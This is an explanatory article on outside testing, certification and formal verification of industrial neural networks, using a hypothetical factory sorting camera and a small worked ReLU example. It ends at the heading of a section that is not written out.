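# Third-Party Testing of Neural Networks for Robustness and Interpretability in Industry

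## What a neural network testing service does

Neural network testing services examine a trained neural network, or the machine that contains it, for a company that uses or sells it. These networks inspect products, control machines, predict when equipment needs maintenance, or interpret data from cameras and other sensors. The company usually already knows how often the network is right on the company's own test data. An outside tester tries to find out what happens when the data change, what the output depends on, and whether the installed system behaves like the one tested. In this trade, *robustness* means the ability of a network or system to keep behaving as specified when its inputs or operating conditions change. *Interpretability* means the extent to which people can understand what the output depends on.

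### A trained network as a function

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in layers. An input layer takes in the data (for instance, the brightness of every pixel in a photograph), one or more hidden layers transform those numbers in turn, and an output layer gives the result. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear rule, the *activation function*, to the sum. A whole layer's output is *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* holds the incoming numbers, *W* the weights and *b* the constants, and σ is the activation function.

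A common choice for σ leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For example, a unit with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of 1. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4, which the unit passes to the next layer. If the second input rises to 0.9, the sum falls to −0.7 and the unit passes on zero instead.

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed mathematical function. The same input always gives the same output, apart from small differences in computer arithmetic. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), international standard 24029-2, treats an image classifier as a function that takes the pixel intensities, computes a probability for each possible class, and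 returns the label with the highest probability. The weights define the whole function, but a network can have millions of them, and nobody can tell how it will behave just by reading them.

High accuracy on test data does not guarantee that a network will work reliably in use. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the network labels correctly, and it predicts future accuracy only if future inputs come from the same source in the same proportions. As examples where this condition did not hold, Schweighofer and colleagues cite industrial inspection models that failed after someone changed the inspection system's configuration, and leading image classifiers that lost accuracy on new test sets collected by the original protocol. Even when the inputs do not change, accuracy is an average and can hide complete failure on one group of inputs. If 80% of the parts on a production line are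 blue and the rest are red, a network that labels every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly is 80% accurate. A network may also label a photograph correctly but mislabel it when a single pixel is changed.

### Four properties, and a camera to show them on

ISO/IEC defines four properties relevant to such questions. In a hypothetical factory, a camera above a conveyor belt photographs painted metal parts. A network labels each photograph "good" or "faulty", and a gate pushes the parts labeled faulty off the belt.

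*Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The network is stable against lighting if a scratched part keeps the label "faulty" at every brightness from 20% below to 20% above the usual setting. A tester can check whether the output varies by less than a threshold over a given range, or find how far the range can grow before the output changes. The result must hold throughout the range, so passing on the photographs in a test set is not enough. The tester also needs to know that the correct output is the same throughout the range. Stability alone does not make a network useful, because a network that labels every part "good" is perfectly stable.

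*Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. Suppose the network's "faulty" score for a sound part rises from 0.10 to 0.45 as the lamp dims, and the gate rejects parts at 0.50. The label is stable, but the score is sensitive to light, and a slightly dimmer lamp would send good parts to scrap. Sensitivity is not a fault in itself, since a scratch should change the score substantially. A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the standard's own definition. The definition is the one to follow, so a more sensitive network is one whose output varies more.

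*Relevance* ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. In a photograph of a scratched part, the pixels along the scratch should rank highest. If the pixels of a batch number in the corner rank highest, the network has probably learned which batches had defects. Testers often build these rankings from attributions, explanations that give each input a number for its share in one output. The results need to be interpreted with some caution. Schweighofer and colleagues' list of typical findings from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits includes developers who trusted a model too much because an explanation method highlighted the centre of the object.

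*Reachability* is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. The whole sorter has such states, because the position of the gate and the place of each part on the belt change with every label, but a network that only labels single photographs has none. A tester might ask whether any sequence of parts can leave the gate half open just as a faulty part arrives.

Robustness properties can also be local or global. A local property concerns one given input and those close to it, as in ISO/IEC's example of a photograph of a car that should keep its label under any rotation within 5 degrees. The result does not carry over to other photographs. A global property covers every input in the domain. In aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning, engineers can write down the valid range of each. This is much harder for images, because someone would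 have to define which grids of pixel values are photographs of painted metal parts. Local checks are more common for that reason, and a sorting camera that has passed 500 of them has been checked only on those 500 photographs and slight variations of them.

### One engagement, from claim to retest

The work on the sorting camera starts with a robustness claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) defines this as a statement that a named system keeps stated behaviour under stated conditions, judged by a stated criterion. An example is "The sorter with network version 3.2 labels at least 90% of parts correctly when the lamp is up to 20% dimmer than usual." "The sorter is robust" does not qualify, because no observation could refute it. A claim about brightness needs evidence from brightness tests, and passing those tests does not show that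 the sorter can handle blur.

Customer and tester then agree on the *domain*, the set of inputs for which the claim should hold, defined by measurable attributes. Schweighofer and colleagues, who use the example of a network that finds scratches in painted metal parts, ask for a description of how the inputs arise in practice, what technical conditions they must meet (part sizes, colours, camera resolution), and how to draw test samples. The sampling rule affects how to interpret a score. If blue parts outnumber red ones four to one in practice, a random sample will have roughly the same mix, and the overall score can hide a failure on red parts. With equal numbers of each colour, an overall accuracy of 80% requires at least 60% on the red parts. Auditors have found systems intended for use across Europe whose data came only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and data sets in which an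 image filter imitated operating conditions that nobody had photographed.

The tester's level of access limits which tests are possible. With *black-box access*, the tester can only send photographs and see labels. *White-box access* adds the weights and the intermediate values inside the network. *Outside-the-box access*, in Owotogbe and colleagues' terms, gives the tester code, data, documentation and the customer's internal test results. Proving something about the network requires the weights, and searching for training photographs among the test photographs requires the data. Software testers also use "black-box" and "white-box" in a slightly different sense, recorded by ISO/IEC, to describe whether they derive tests from the specified inputs and outputs or from the internal structure.

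The tests usually begin with unaltered held-out photographs. The tester then applies *perturbations*, defined changes such as noise, blur, rotation or a shift in brightness, and runs the photographs again. Search programs can look for the smallest change that alters the network's label. If the tester has the network's weights, a proof tool can try to prove that the label stays the same across a whole range of brightness.

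Darkening an image file only approximates dim lighting, so some tests need the physical machine. LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, tests robots, drones and intelligent cameras on platforms at three levels of realism. The first, a simulator, can run several million variations of the surroundings, but when it simulates a robot, it tests only the algorithm, not the control loop or the robot's real processing time. The second places the actual device in front of a 300-degree screen, so its on-board computer has to keep up. The third is a physical course with a climatic chamber. Testers can try fewer conditions on the more realistic platforms.

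An *acceptance criterion* turns the results into pass or fail, and both sides should set it before anyone sees the results. "At least 90% correct" is incomplete because it doesn't limit the probability of wrongly passing a network. In a worked example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a network that labels 94 of 100 parts correctly does not pass. A network whose true accuracy is only 90% would do at least that well in 11.7% of such samples, and the usual limit for this kind of error is 5%. With 188 of 200 correct, also 94%, the probability drops to 3.2% and the network passes.

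The tester then writes a report. In one security-oriented service at agrifoodTEF, the EU's testing facility for farming and food, the report contains a summary, the weaknesses found, the resulting threats, risk levels and suggested countermeasures. For the sorter, it might say that red parts are mislabelled below 85% of normal brightness, that the risk is high, and that a light sensor should stop the belt. agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments* gives 3 to 12 months for an engagement at LNE, from the first meetings on procedure to the report.

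All of this is testing, which yields observations under particular conditions. In an *audit*, the auditor also judges whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and states the scope and limits of that judgement. Owotogbe and colleagues count logs, monitoring data and documentation as evidence alongside test results. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have, for example, found images from a single video sequence in both the training data and the test data. A network can then score well by matching near copies. An auditor with access to the data can find this problem, which rerunning the same test would not expose.

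Buyers also need to distinguish *verification* from *validation*. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. Suppose a sorter finds every scratch longer than 2 mm, as its specification requires, but customers keep returning parts with dents. The sorter has passed verification but failed validation. Providers use the words loosely. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* uses "evaluation" to mean checking conformity to specifications, which is verification. Numalis' *Neural network validation*, a French software company's sales page, offers proofs of robustness, which are also verification because proving a property does not show that it was the right one to prove.

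The last step is retesting, because evidence goes out of date when the production data, the network or the operating conditions change. For the sorter, that could mean a new lamp, a new paint supplier or a retrained network. Certification instead follows a fixed schedule. LNE audits again at 12 and 24 months and renews the certificate after three years. A lamp replaced a month after an audit would therefore run for eleven months before the next one, so it is better for a contract to specify which changes trigger a new test as well as the test dates.

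### Who offers such tests

Some providers sell software. Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* describes a tool that customers can use online or install on their own premises. The tool uses abstract interpretation, a method that calculates with a whole set of inputs at once. Numalis says users can define the perturbations that matter to them, check areas that millions of single tests would not fully cover, compare successive versions of a network, and export documentation on robustness and explanations. The company bases its marketing of the tool on the ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards, which its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, edits. Numalis presents his role as a commitment to standardisation, and it indicates expertise, but it is not independent evidence that the tool works. A manufacturer that runs Saimple in-house is testing its own network, so this is not third-party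 testing, even though another company made the software.

Research institutes offer both ready-made tools and work to order. *Robuscope*, from the German institute for cognitive systems Fraunhofer IKS, is an online check for image classification. The customer uploads a file of results, without sharing the network or the photographs, and receives an assessment of how reliable the predictions and their confidence estimates are, with general advice on improvement. The tool has less than black-box access. It cannot send the network a darker photograph, for example, so it can cover changed inputs only if the customer has already run them. The institute recommends at least 30 data points per class, which is a small sample for a safety question. A sorter that catches 30 faulty parts out of 30 could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 9.5% of them. The French research institute CEA-List (2022) describes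 supplying validation tools and methods to order for a neural network at the energy engineering company Technip Energies. It also develops PyRAT, a tool for checking the robustness of networks in critical systems.

The European Union subsidises testing and experimentation facilities, including AI-MATTERS, the one for manufacturing. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment* describes pilot production lines and semi-operational factory settings where companies can try out technologies including visual inspection systems like the sorting camera. The Danish Technological Institute's *AI-MATTERS* lists a Danish partner's services: a desk study of the economic potential, a test in a generic manufacturing context that leads to a certification or suitability report, and an experiment designed for one customer's requirements. According to LNE, start-ups and small or medium-sized companies in the EU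 can get a discount on facility services if their prototype is fairly close to market.

Futurium describes one success from AI-MATTERS, in which CASP, a software company, tested a module that plans the work of several robots. The time for minor reconfigurations fell from one or two months to 5.5 hours, with 100% collision avoidance and 100% uptime during the tests. These figures measure performance, and the two 100% results don't support a claim of robustness because Futurium doesn't report the number of trials or the disturbances that the robots had to cope with.

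Finally, certification bodies issue certificates, which differ in what they cover. LNE's certificate covers a company's processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI functions, but sets no requirements for the functions themselves. A factory that buys a sorting camera from a certified maker therefore can't tell from the certificate how often the camera makes mistakes. LNE tests individual systems as a separate service, and claims to have done more than 1,500 evaluations. The German testing company DEKRA also advertises both kinds of service: audits of system quality, and technical assessments of data quality, model robustness and deployment.

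TÜV AUSTRIA combines the two in one scheme. Its *Solution* page lists a requirements check, a document audit with interviews, and a technical inspection of the network and its protection against manipulation. Certification follows, with yearly monitoring and recertification after three years. The scheme accepts only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as the sorting camera does. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) claimed that this was the only certificate on the market to cover the quality of the finished product as well as its development.

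These bodies define robustness differently. For its service in agrifoodTEF's *AI robustness evaluation based on testing datasets*, LNE defines it as producing correct outputs in all foreseeable normal operating conditions. TÜV AUSTRIA's definition, given by Schweighofer and colleagues, is maintaining a certain level of performance under deviations from the application domain. If the domain allows for a lamp 10% dimmer than usual, LNE's definition covers that lamp, while TÜV AUSTRIA's covers one that has dimmed by half. Two robustness tests of the same camera could therefore examine conditions that do not overlap.

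According to TÜV AUSTRIA's own white paper, its certification scheme is not accredited and does not replace the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Schweighofer and colleagues call the certificate a statement of conformity to a set of requirements. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) objects that the public cannot see the full catalogue of those requirements, so other auditors cannot use it to certify a system themselves.

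## Mathematical proofs about a trained network

Tools such as Numalis' Saimple and CEA-List's PyRAT perform *formal verification*. This produces either a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a domain, or a counterexample, which is an input in the domain for which the property fails.

### The verification problem

Let *f* be the function that the network computes and *D* the domain. The verification problem is to show that *f*(*x*) > 0 for every input *x* in *D*. Many useful properties fit this form. For example, if a photograph should keep the label "scratch", *f* can be the score for "scratch" minus the score for "dent". A network with ten labels has nine such differences, all of which must stay positive.

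There are too many possible inputs to settle the question by trying them one at a time. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. If each pixel could take just two values, there would be 2^784 images to check, a number with 237 digits.

According to ISO/IEC, a formal method yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample is the easiest to check, since the customer can feed it to the network and look at the output. An inconclusive result means the tool's calculation was too coarse or ran out of time. It is not evidence for or against the network, so a test report should count inconclusive results separately from failures.

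A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it confirms every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound.

The methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that a machine decides whether to accept a coated part from two sensor voltages, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can be negative. Its network has two hidden units and one output:

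*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5

ReLU, the activation function from the previous section, turns negative sums into zero. The machine accepts a part if the output *y* is above 0. For a good part with voltages (1, 0.5), *h*₁ is 1.5, *h*₂ is 0.5 and *y* is 1.5, so the machine accepts it. The customer wants to know whether the machine would still accept the part if each voltage drifted by up to 0.5. The domain is then every pair with *x*₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and *x*₂ between 0 and 1, and the permitted drift of 0.5 is its *radius*.

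### Calculating with ranges instead of numbers

*Interval propagation* replaces each number in the network with a range. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and so does *h*₁. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1.5. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is below 0, so the result is inconclusive.

The bound is correct but too pessimistic. An output of −0.5 would require *h*₁ at its lowest, which happens only when *x*₁ is 0.5, and *h*₂ at its highest, which happens only when *x*₁ is 1.5, so no part can produce it. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simpler example. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for quantities that depend on the same input, as nearly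 all quantities in a neural network do. But it is fast, because each operation in the network requires only about two operations on bounds.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines and writes the bounds as formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the sum *z* that enters a unit ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

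The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. For *h*₂, *l* is −0.5 and *u* is 1.5, so *h*₂ is at most 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.375. The other unit needs no approximation, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive throughout the domain and *h*₁ simply equals it. Substituting both into the output gives

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ + 0.125.

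The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0, where it equals 0.25. This proves that the output is above 0 for every pair of voltages in the domain.

Singh and colleagues built this method into a tool called DeepPoly, which substitutes the formulas backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. A ReLU has two natural lower bounds, 0 and *z* itself. Keeping both would make the number of formulas grow exponentially, so DeepPoly keeps only the one that encloses the smaller area. The computation needed to bound one unit then grows with the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's size. CROWN, another family of bounds, also uses linear formulas tailored to the ReLU.

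*Zonotopes* are another way to track how later values depend on the inputs. The tester writes *x*₁ as 1 + 0.5*e*₁ and *x*₂ as 0.5 + 0.5*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The sum of the voltages is then 1.5 + 0.5*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂, and their difference is 0.5 + 0.5*e*₁ − 0.5*e*₂. Subtracting the difference from the sum cancels *e*₁ and leaves 1 + *e*₂. This correctly ranges from 0 to 2, whereas intervals would give −1 to 3.

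A ReLU whose input can change sign needs a new unknown, *e*₃, to cover the approximation error. A zonotope can enclose *h*₂ in the band 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1875 + 0.1875*e*₃. The output is then 1.4375 + 0.125*e*₁ + 0.875*e*₂ − 0.1875*e*₃, which ranges from 0.25 to 2.625. The lower bound matches the one from linear relaxation because both methods use the same upper line for *h*₂. The upper bound is slightly worse than DeepPoly's 2.5 (the true maximum) because the band must have parallel sides, while DeepPoly can choose a different slope for its lower line.

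In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the difference was often larger. They tried to prove that a network would keep its labels for images of digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepPoly succeeded for 69% of the images and DeepZ, a zonotope tool, for 46%. The results were more mixed on a larger network of a type common in image recognition, which its developers had trained to resist such changes. For changes of up to 0.3, DeepPoly succeeded for 43% of the images and DeepZ for 37%, but DeepPoly took 88 seconds per image and DeepZ took 17. For changes of up to 0.2, DeepZ's success rate was one percentage point higher than DeepPoly's.

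All these methods are forms of abstract interpretation, in which a tool calculates with a simple shape that contains every value the network could produce. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues call the approach "sound, but incomplete" in *AI2*. If the whole shape lies above 0, so do all the real outputs, but the shape can extend below 0 even when no real output does.

### Splitting the problem into cases

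The approximation error in the example comes from one unit, *h*₂, which is on for some voltages in the domain and off for others. *Branch and bound* removes the error by treating the two cases separately.

If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the output is 2*x*₂ + 0.5. This is at least 0.5 because *x*₂ is never negative here. If *x*₁ is smaller than *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.5, which is at least 1 even if the tool ignores the condition that *x*₁ is smaller than *x*₂. The exact minimum is therefore 0.5, which the network reaches whenever *x*₂ is 0.

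At radius 0.5, linear relaxation already gives a proof, and splitting only tightens the bound. At radius 0.7, linear relaxation alone fails because its bound falls to −0.35, but splitting gives a proof because the minimums in the two cases are at least 0.1 and 0.6. A branch-and-bound tool would start with the relaxed bound, which is quick to compute, and split when that bound was inconclusive. It then bounds each case, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the others again.

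With exact results, the tester can also find the largest stable domain. The output stays above 0 for every radius below 0.75 and reaches 0 at 0.75, where *x*₂ is −0.25. At radius 0.8, the domain contains a counterexample. At the voltages (1, −0.3), *h*₁ is 0.7, *h*₂ is 1.3 and *y* is −0.1, so the machine would reject the part.

Solvers do the same job by treating the network as a set of equations. An *SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for numbers that keep the voltages in the domain, satisfy each unit's equation, and make *y* 0 or less. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. General SMT solvers treat each ReLU as an either-or choice, which in the worst case means solving 2^*n* separate problems for *n* units.

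*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name that postpones these choices. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after it has had to repair that unit five times.

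A *mixed-integer* solver represents the choice as a switch that can only be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the general encoding. For the example it introduces a switch *z* and a spare quantity *s*, both applying to *h*₂:

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *h*₂ − *s*, with 0 ≤ *h*₂ ≤ 1.5(1 − *z*) and 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 0.5*z*.

When *z* is 0, *s* must be 0 and the unit is on, and when *z* is 1, *h*₂ must be 0 and the unit is off. The numbers 1.5 and 0.5 come from the interval bounds, so even an exact solver starts with interval propagation. If *z* can take fractional values, the conditions reduce to *h*₂ ≤ 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.375, the line from the relaxation. The exact and approximate methods therefore differ only in whether they require *z* to be a whole number.

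| Method | Lower bound on *y* at radius 0.5 | Proves the example for radii below | Sound | Complete | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.5 | 0.375 | Yes | No | About twice that of running the network |
| Zonotopes | 0.25 | 0.583 | Yes | No | Grows with the number of unknowns carried for each unit |
| Linear relaxation (DeepPoly) | 0.25 | 0.583 | Yes | No | For each unit, layers × (widest layer)² |
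| Branch and bound, SMT or mixed-integer solver | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Up to 2^*k* cases for *k* units that can switch |

The entries for soundness assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can invalidate them. A customer should ask which method produced a result, because an interval tool would report a stable radius of 0.375 for a network whose real stable radius is twice as large. ISO/IEC allows a stability criterion to be used to compare networks if the task, domain and objective are the same. The verifier should also be the same, since differences in the results may otherwise come from the tools instead of the networks.

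### Why exact verification can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that the exact problem for ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, for example a domain and a wrong output. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short piece of evidence for "yes", here the input itself, can be checked quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

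The proof turns a known hard problem into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each of a list of variables so that every clause in a formula holds, where a clause might be "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Katz and colleagues represent true as 1 and false as 0, and build a small piece of network for each clause:

*c* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃).

Here *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the clause's three terms, with 1 − *x* standing for "not *x*". If at least one term is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and *c* is 1; if all three are 0, *c* is 0. A final unit adds the *c* values of all the clauses. For a formula with *n* clauses, some input makes the total equal *n* exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly check this for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

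The theorem holds, but its original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. Network inputs can be fractions, so the proof must exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by adding units that compute ReLU(ε − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1 + ε) for a small number ε, and requiring a result between 0 and ε. But an input of 0.5 gives 0, which this condition allows. Requiring a result of exactly ε would work, since only 0 and 1 produce it. Sälzer and Lange also proved that a counterexample always has a reasonably short description, which Katz and colleagues had not shown.

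They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Once a tool has chosen "on" or "off" for every unit, only linear inequalities remain, and these are quick to solve. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which is at most four in the two-input example but up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, in a network with 300 units.

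A customer who wants a proof is instead asking whether the property holds for every input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies this problem as coNP-complete, which means that a "no" answer has short evidence. The tester can hand over an input that violates the property, and the customer can confirm the violation by running the network once. If the property does hold, no general way is known to make every proof short enough to check quickly.

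*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem remains coNP-complete even when the network is restricted to one input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four units wide, as long as the number of layers can grow. Approximating the minimum is also hard, because telling a minimum of exactly 0 from one well above 0 is NP-hard for these networks.

If the number of layers and inputs is fixed, a tool can list every combination of on and off units that occurs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study this enumeration in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* as a way to decide whether a network's output is ever positive. The enumeration takes time proportional to roughly *n*^((ℓ−1)*d*) for ℓ layers and *d* inputs. For one hidden layer of 50 units (ℓ = 2 and *n* = 50), this formula gives 2,500 with two inputs and about 10^34 with twenty.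 They prove that no method can be essentially faster in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is.

All of these results concern worst-case networks, which might be hard to verify only because their weights have precise values that training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines this possibility mathematically by adding small random noise to every weight. Under another standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier can have an average running time that is polynomial for every starting network, even with this noise, because the gap between safe and unsafe grows with the size of the formula and the noise is too small to close it. This rules out a general guarantee, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the result does not establish how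 often a customer's network will be.

Many verification problems are manageable in practice because few units need splitting. In the example, *h*₁ stays on across the whole domain at radius 0.5, which halves the number of cases before any search begins. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale in 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, but Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of them before tighter bounds settled the rest.

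The general solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested them on eight simple properties of two of these networks, allowing each solver four hours per property. Two SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five, where, according to its logs, it could not avoid splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

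Harder properties still took Reluplex a long time. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total (far fewer than 2^300), and timed out on the other four.

Proofs also take longer as the input domain grows. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved stability at a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds and at 0.1 in about four hours. A wider domain lets more units switch and makes every bound looser. Newer tools have the same problem at a larger scale. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, reports results for α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024. On 926 digit images and a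 network with about 1,000 units, it proved stability for 518 images when each pixel could move by 0.03, and timed out on 68. When the limit rose to 0.05, it proved 160 and timed out on 182. Most of the lost proofs became counterexamples, so the network was less stable at that distance, but timeouts also nearly tripled.

A tester can therefore promise to run a complete verifier, but not to have an answer by a given date. The contract should set a time limit for each property and state how to treat inconclusive results.

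### Whether the property is the one the user needs

A proof establishes only the property that the tester wrote down. Testers cannot write down the natural property for an image classifier, that it labels every image correctly, because nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*. With such a definition, the network would probably be unnecessary.

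Testers usually prove a property they can specify mathematically, most often that an image's label stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. ISO/IEC suggests using "proxy specifications" to verify robustness against changes in weather or lighting. Testers assume that the proxy represents these changes, and the proof does not test that assumption.

For the sorting camera from the previous section, the assumption is easy to check and mostly false. Suppose a tester proves that the label stays the same when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lamp dims by 20%, a pixel at 0.8 falls to 0.64, more than five times the permitted change. A raindrop on an outdoor camera can change a few pixels completely. A worn machine may leave a different texture on the metal, and a new supplier's parts may have a different shape. All of these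 changes lie outside the proven domain. The domain also contains countless speckled images that no lamp or lens would produce, and the verifier takes time to cover those as well.

The mismatch also affects counterexamples. Afzal and colleagues manually checked the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for one network on digit images. In some of them, the altered digit looked like the label the network gave it, such as a 0 that had come to resemble a 6. By their counts, 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, were not real errors, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. For one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 35 of 615, or 5.7%, were not real errors. A customer who rejected a network based only on its number of counterexamples would count some reasonable decisions as faults.

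To reduce false alarms, Afzal and colleagues use several other networks to identify plausible labels for the original image, then search only for changes that lead to a label outside that set. The share of false alarms on the same digit network fell to 3.2%. The method takes little compute, but other networks trained on the same kind of data may share the tested network's mistakes, in which case a real error would be treated as plausible.

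Even in aviation, where the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write the wrong property. Katz and colleagues, for example, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-ranked advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The successful proofs covered only the advice and did not establish that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Bollig notes that the specification for a network that controls a machine usually has to describe behaviour over time, for instance that a quantity which crosses a critical threshold soon falls back below it.

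The best reply to these objections is to write better properties, and several groups have done so. Lemesle and colleagues quote the formal version of the ACAS Xu property about a distant, slow aircraft. It applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. An aviation engineer can judge whether those limits make sense without knowing anything about neural networks. ACAS Xu also had a complete specification, because the networks were meant to replace a large table of correct advice. A tester can therefore require the network's decisions to match the table everywhere, but few industrial networks replace something so well defined.

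Singh and colleagues proved a property about rotation for one image of the digit 3. They let every pixel value change by up to 0.001, then rotated the result by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. The proof failed when they enclosed all the rotated images in a single set of pixel ranges, because the ranges also covered a great many images that no rotation could produce. They then divided the angles into 220 steps of half a degree, divided each step into 300 smaller ones to get tighter pixel ranges, and ran DeepPoly on each of the 220 steps. The proof took about eight minutes. It shows that verifiers can handle a change familiar from practice, though only for one image and a network of 610 hidden units. The proof also depends on the formula used to rotate the image, and a camera that turns relative to the part may not follow that formula exactly.

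A change in lighting or sensor strength can be simpler to express, since one number may describe it. Suppose that both voltages in the example pass through one amplifier, and that its gain falls to a fraction *k* of the normal value. The inputs become (*k*, 0.5*k*) and the output is *k* + 0.5. The machine accepts the part for every *k* from 1 down to 0. The property about independent drift does not cover this whole range, because at zero gain *x*₁ has moved by 1, which is beyond the stable radius of 0.75.

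The proof of stability is valid, but the behavior it proves is a serious defect. At zero gain the amplifier outputs nothing, so every part gives the voltages (0, 0) and the machine accepts them all. The domain should have stopped at the lowest gain at which the voltages still distinguish good parts from bad ones, and only someone who knows the sensors can identify that gain.

Wear and new suppliers are harder, because nobody has a formula for them. Lemesle and colleagues suggest that simulators or image generators may one day help to define such domains, but the proof would then depend on how realistic the simulated images are. For now, a tester can compare the domain with real images. For the sorting camera, that means photographing the same parts under the normal lamp and a dimmed one, and measuring how many of the dimmed photographs fall inside the set that the proof covers. If nearly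 all of them do, the proof is good evidence about dim lighting. If few do, the proof doesn't cover most of the images that the camera will take in dim light.

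## How architecture and size affect what can be proved

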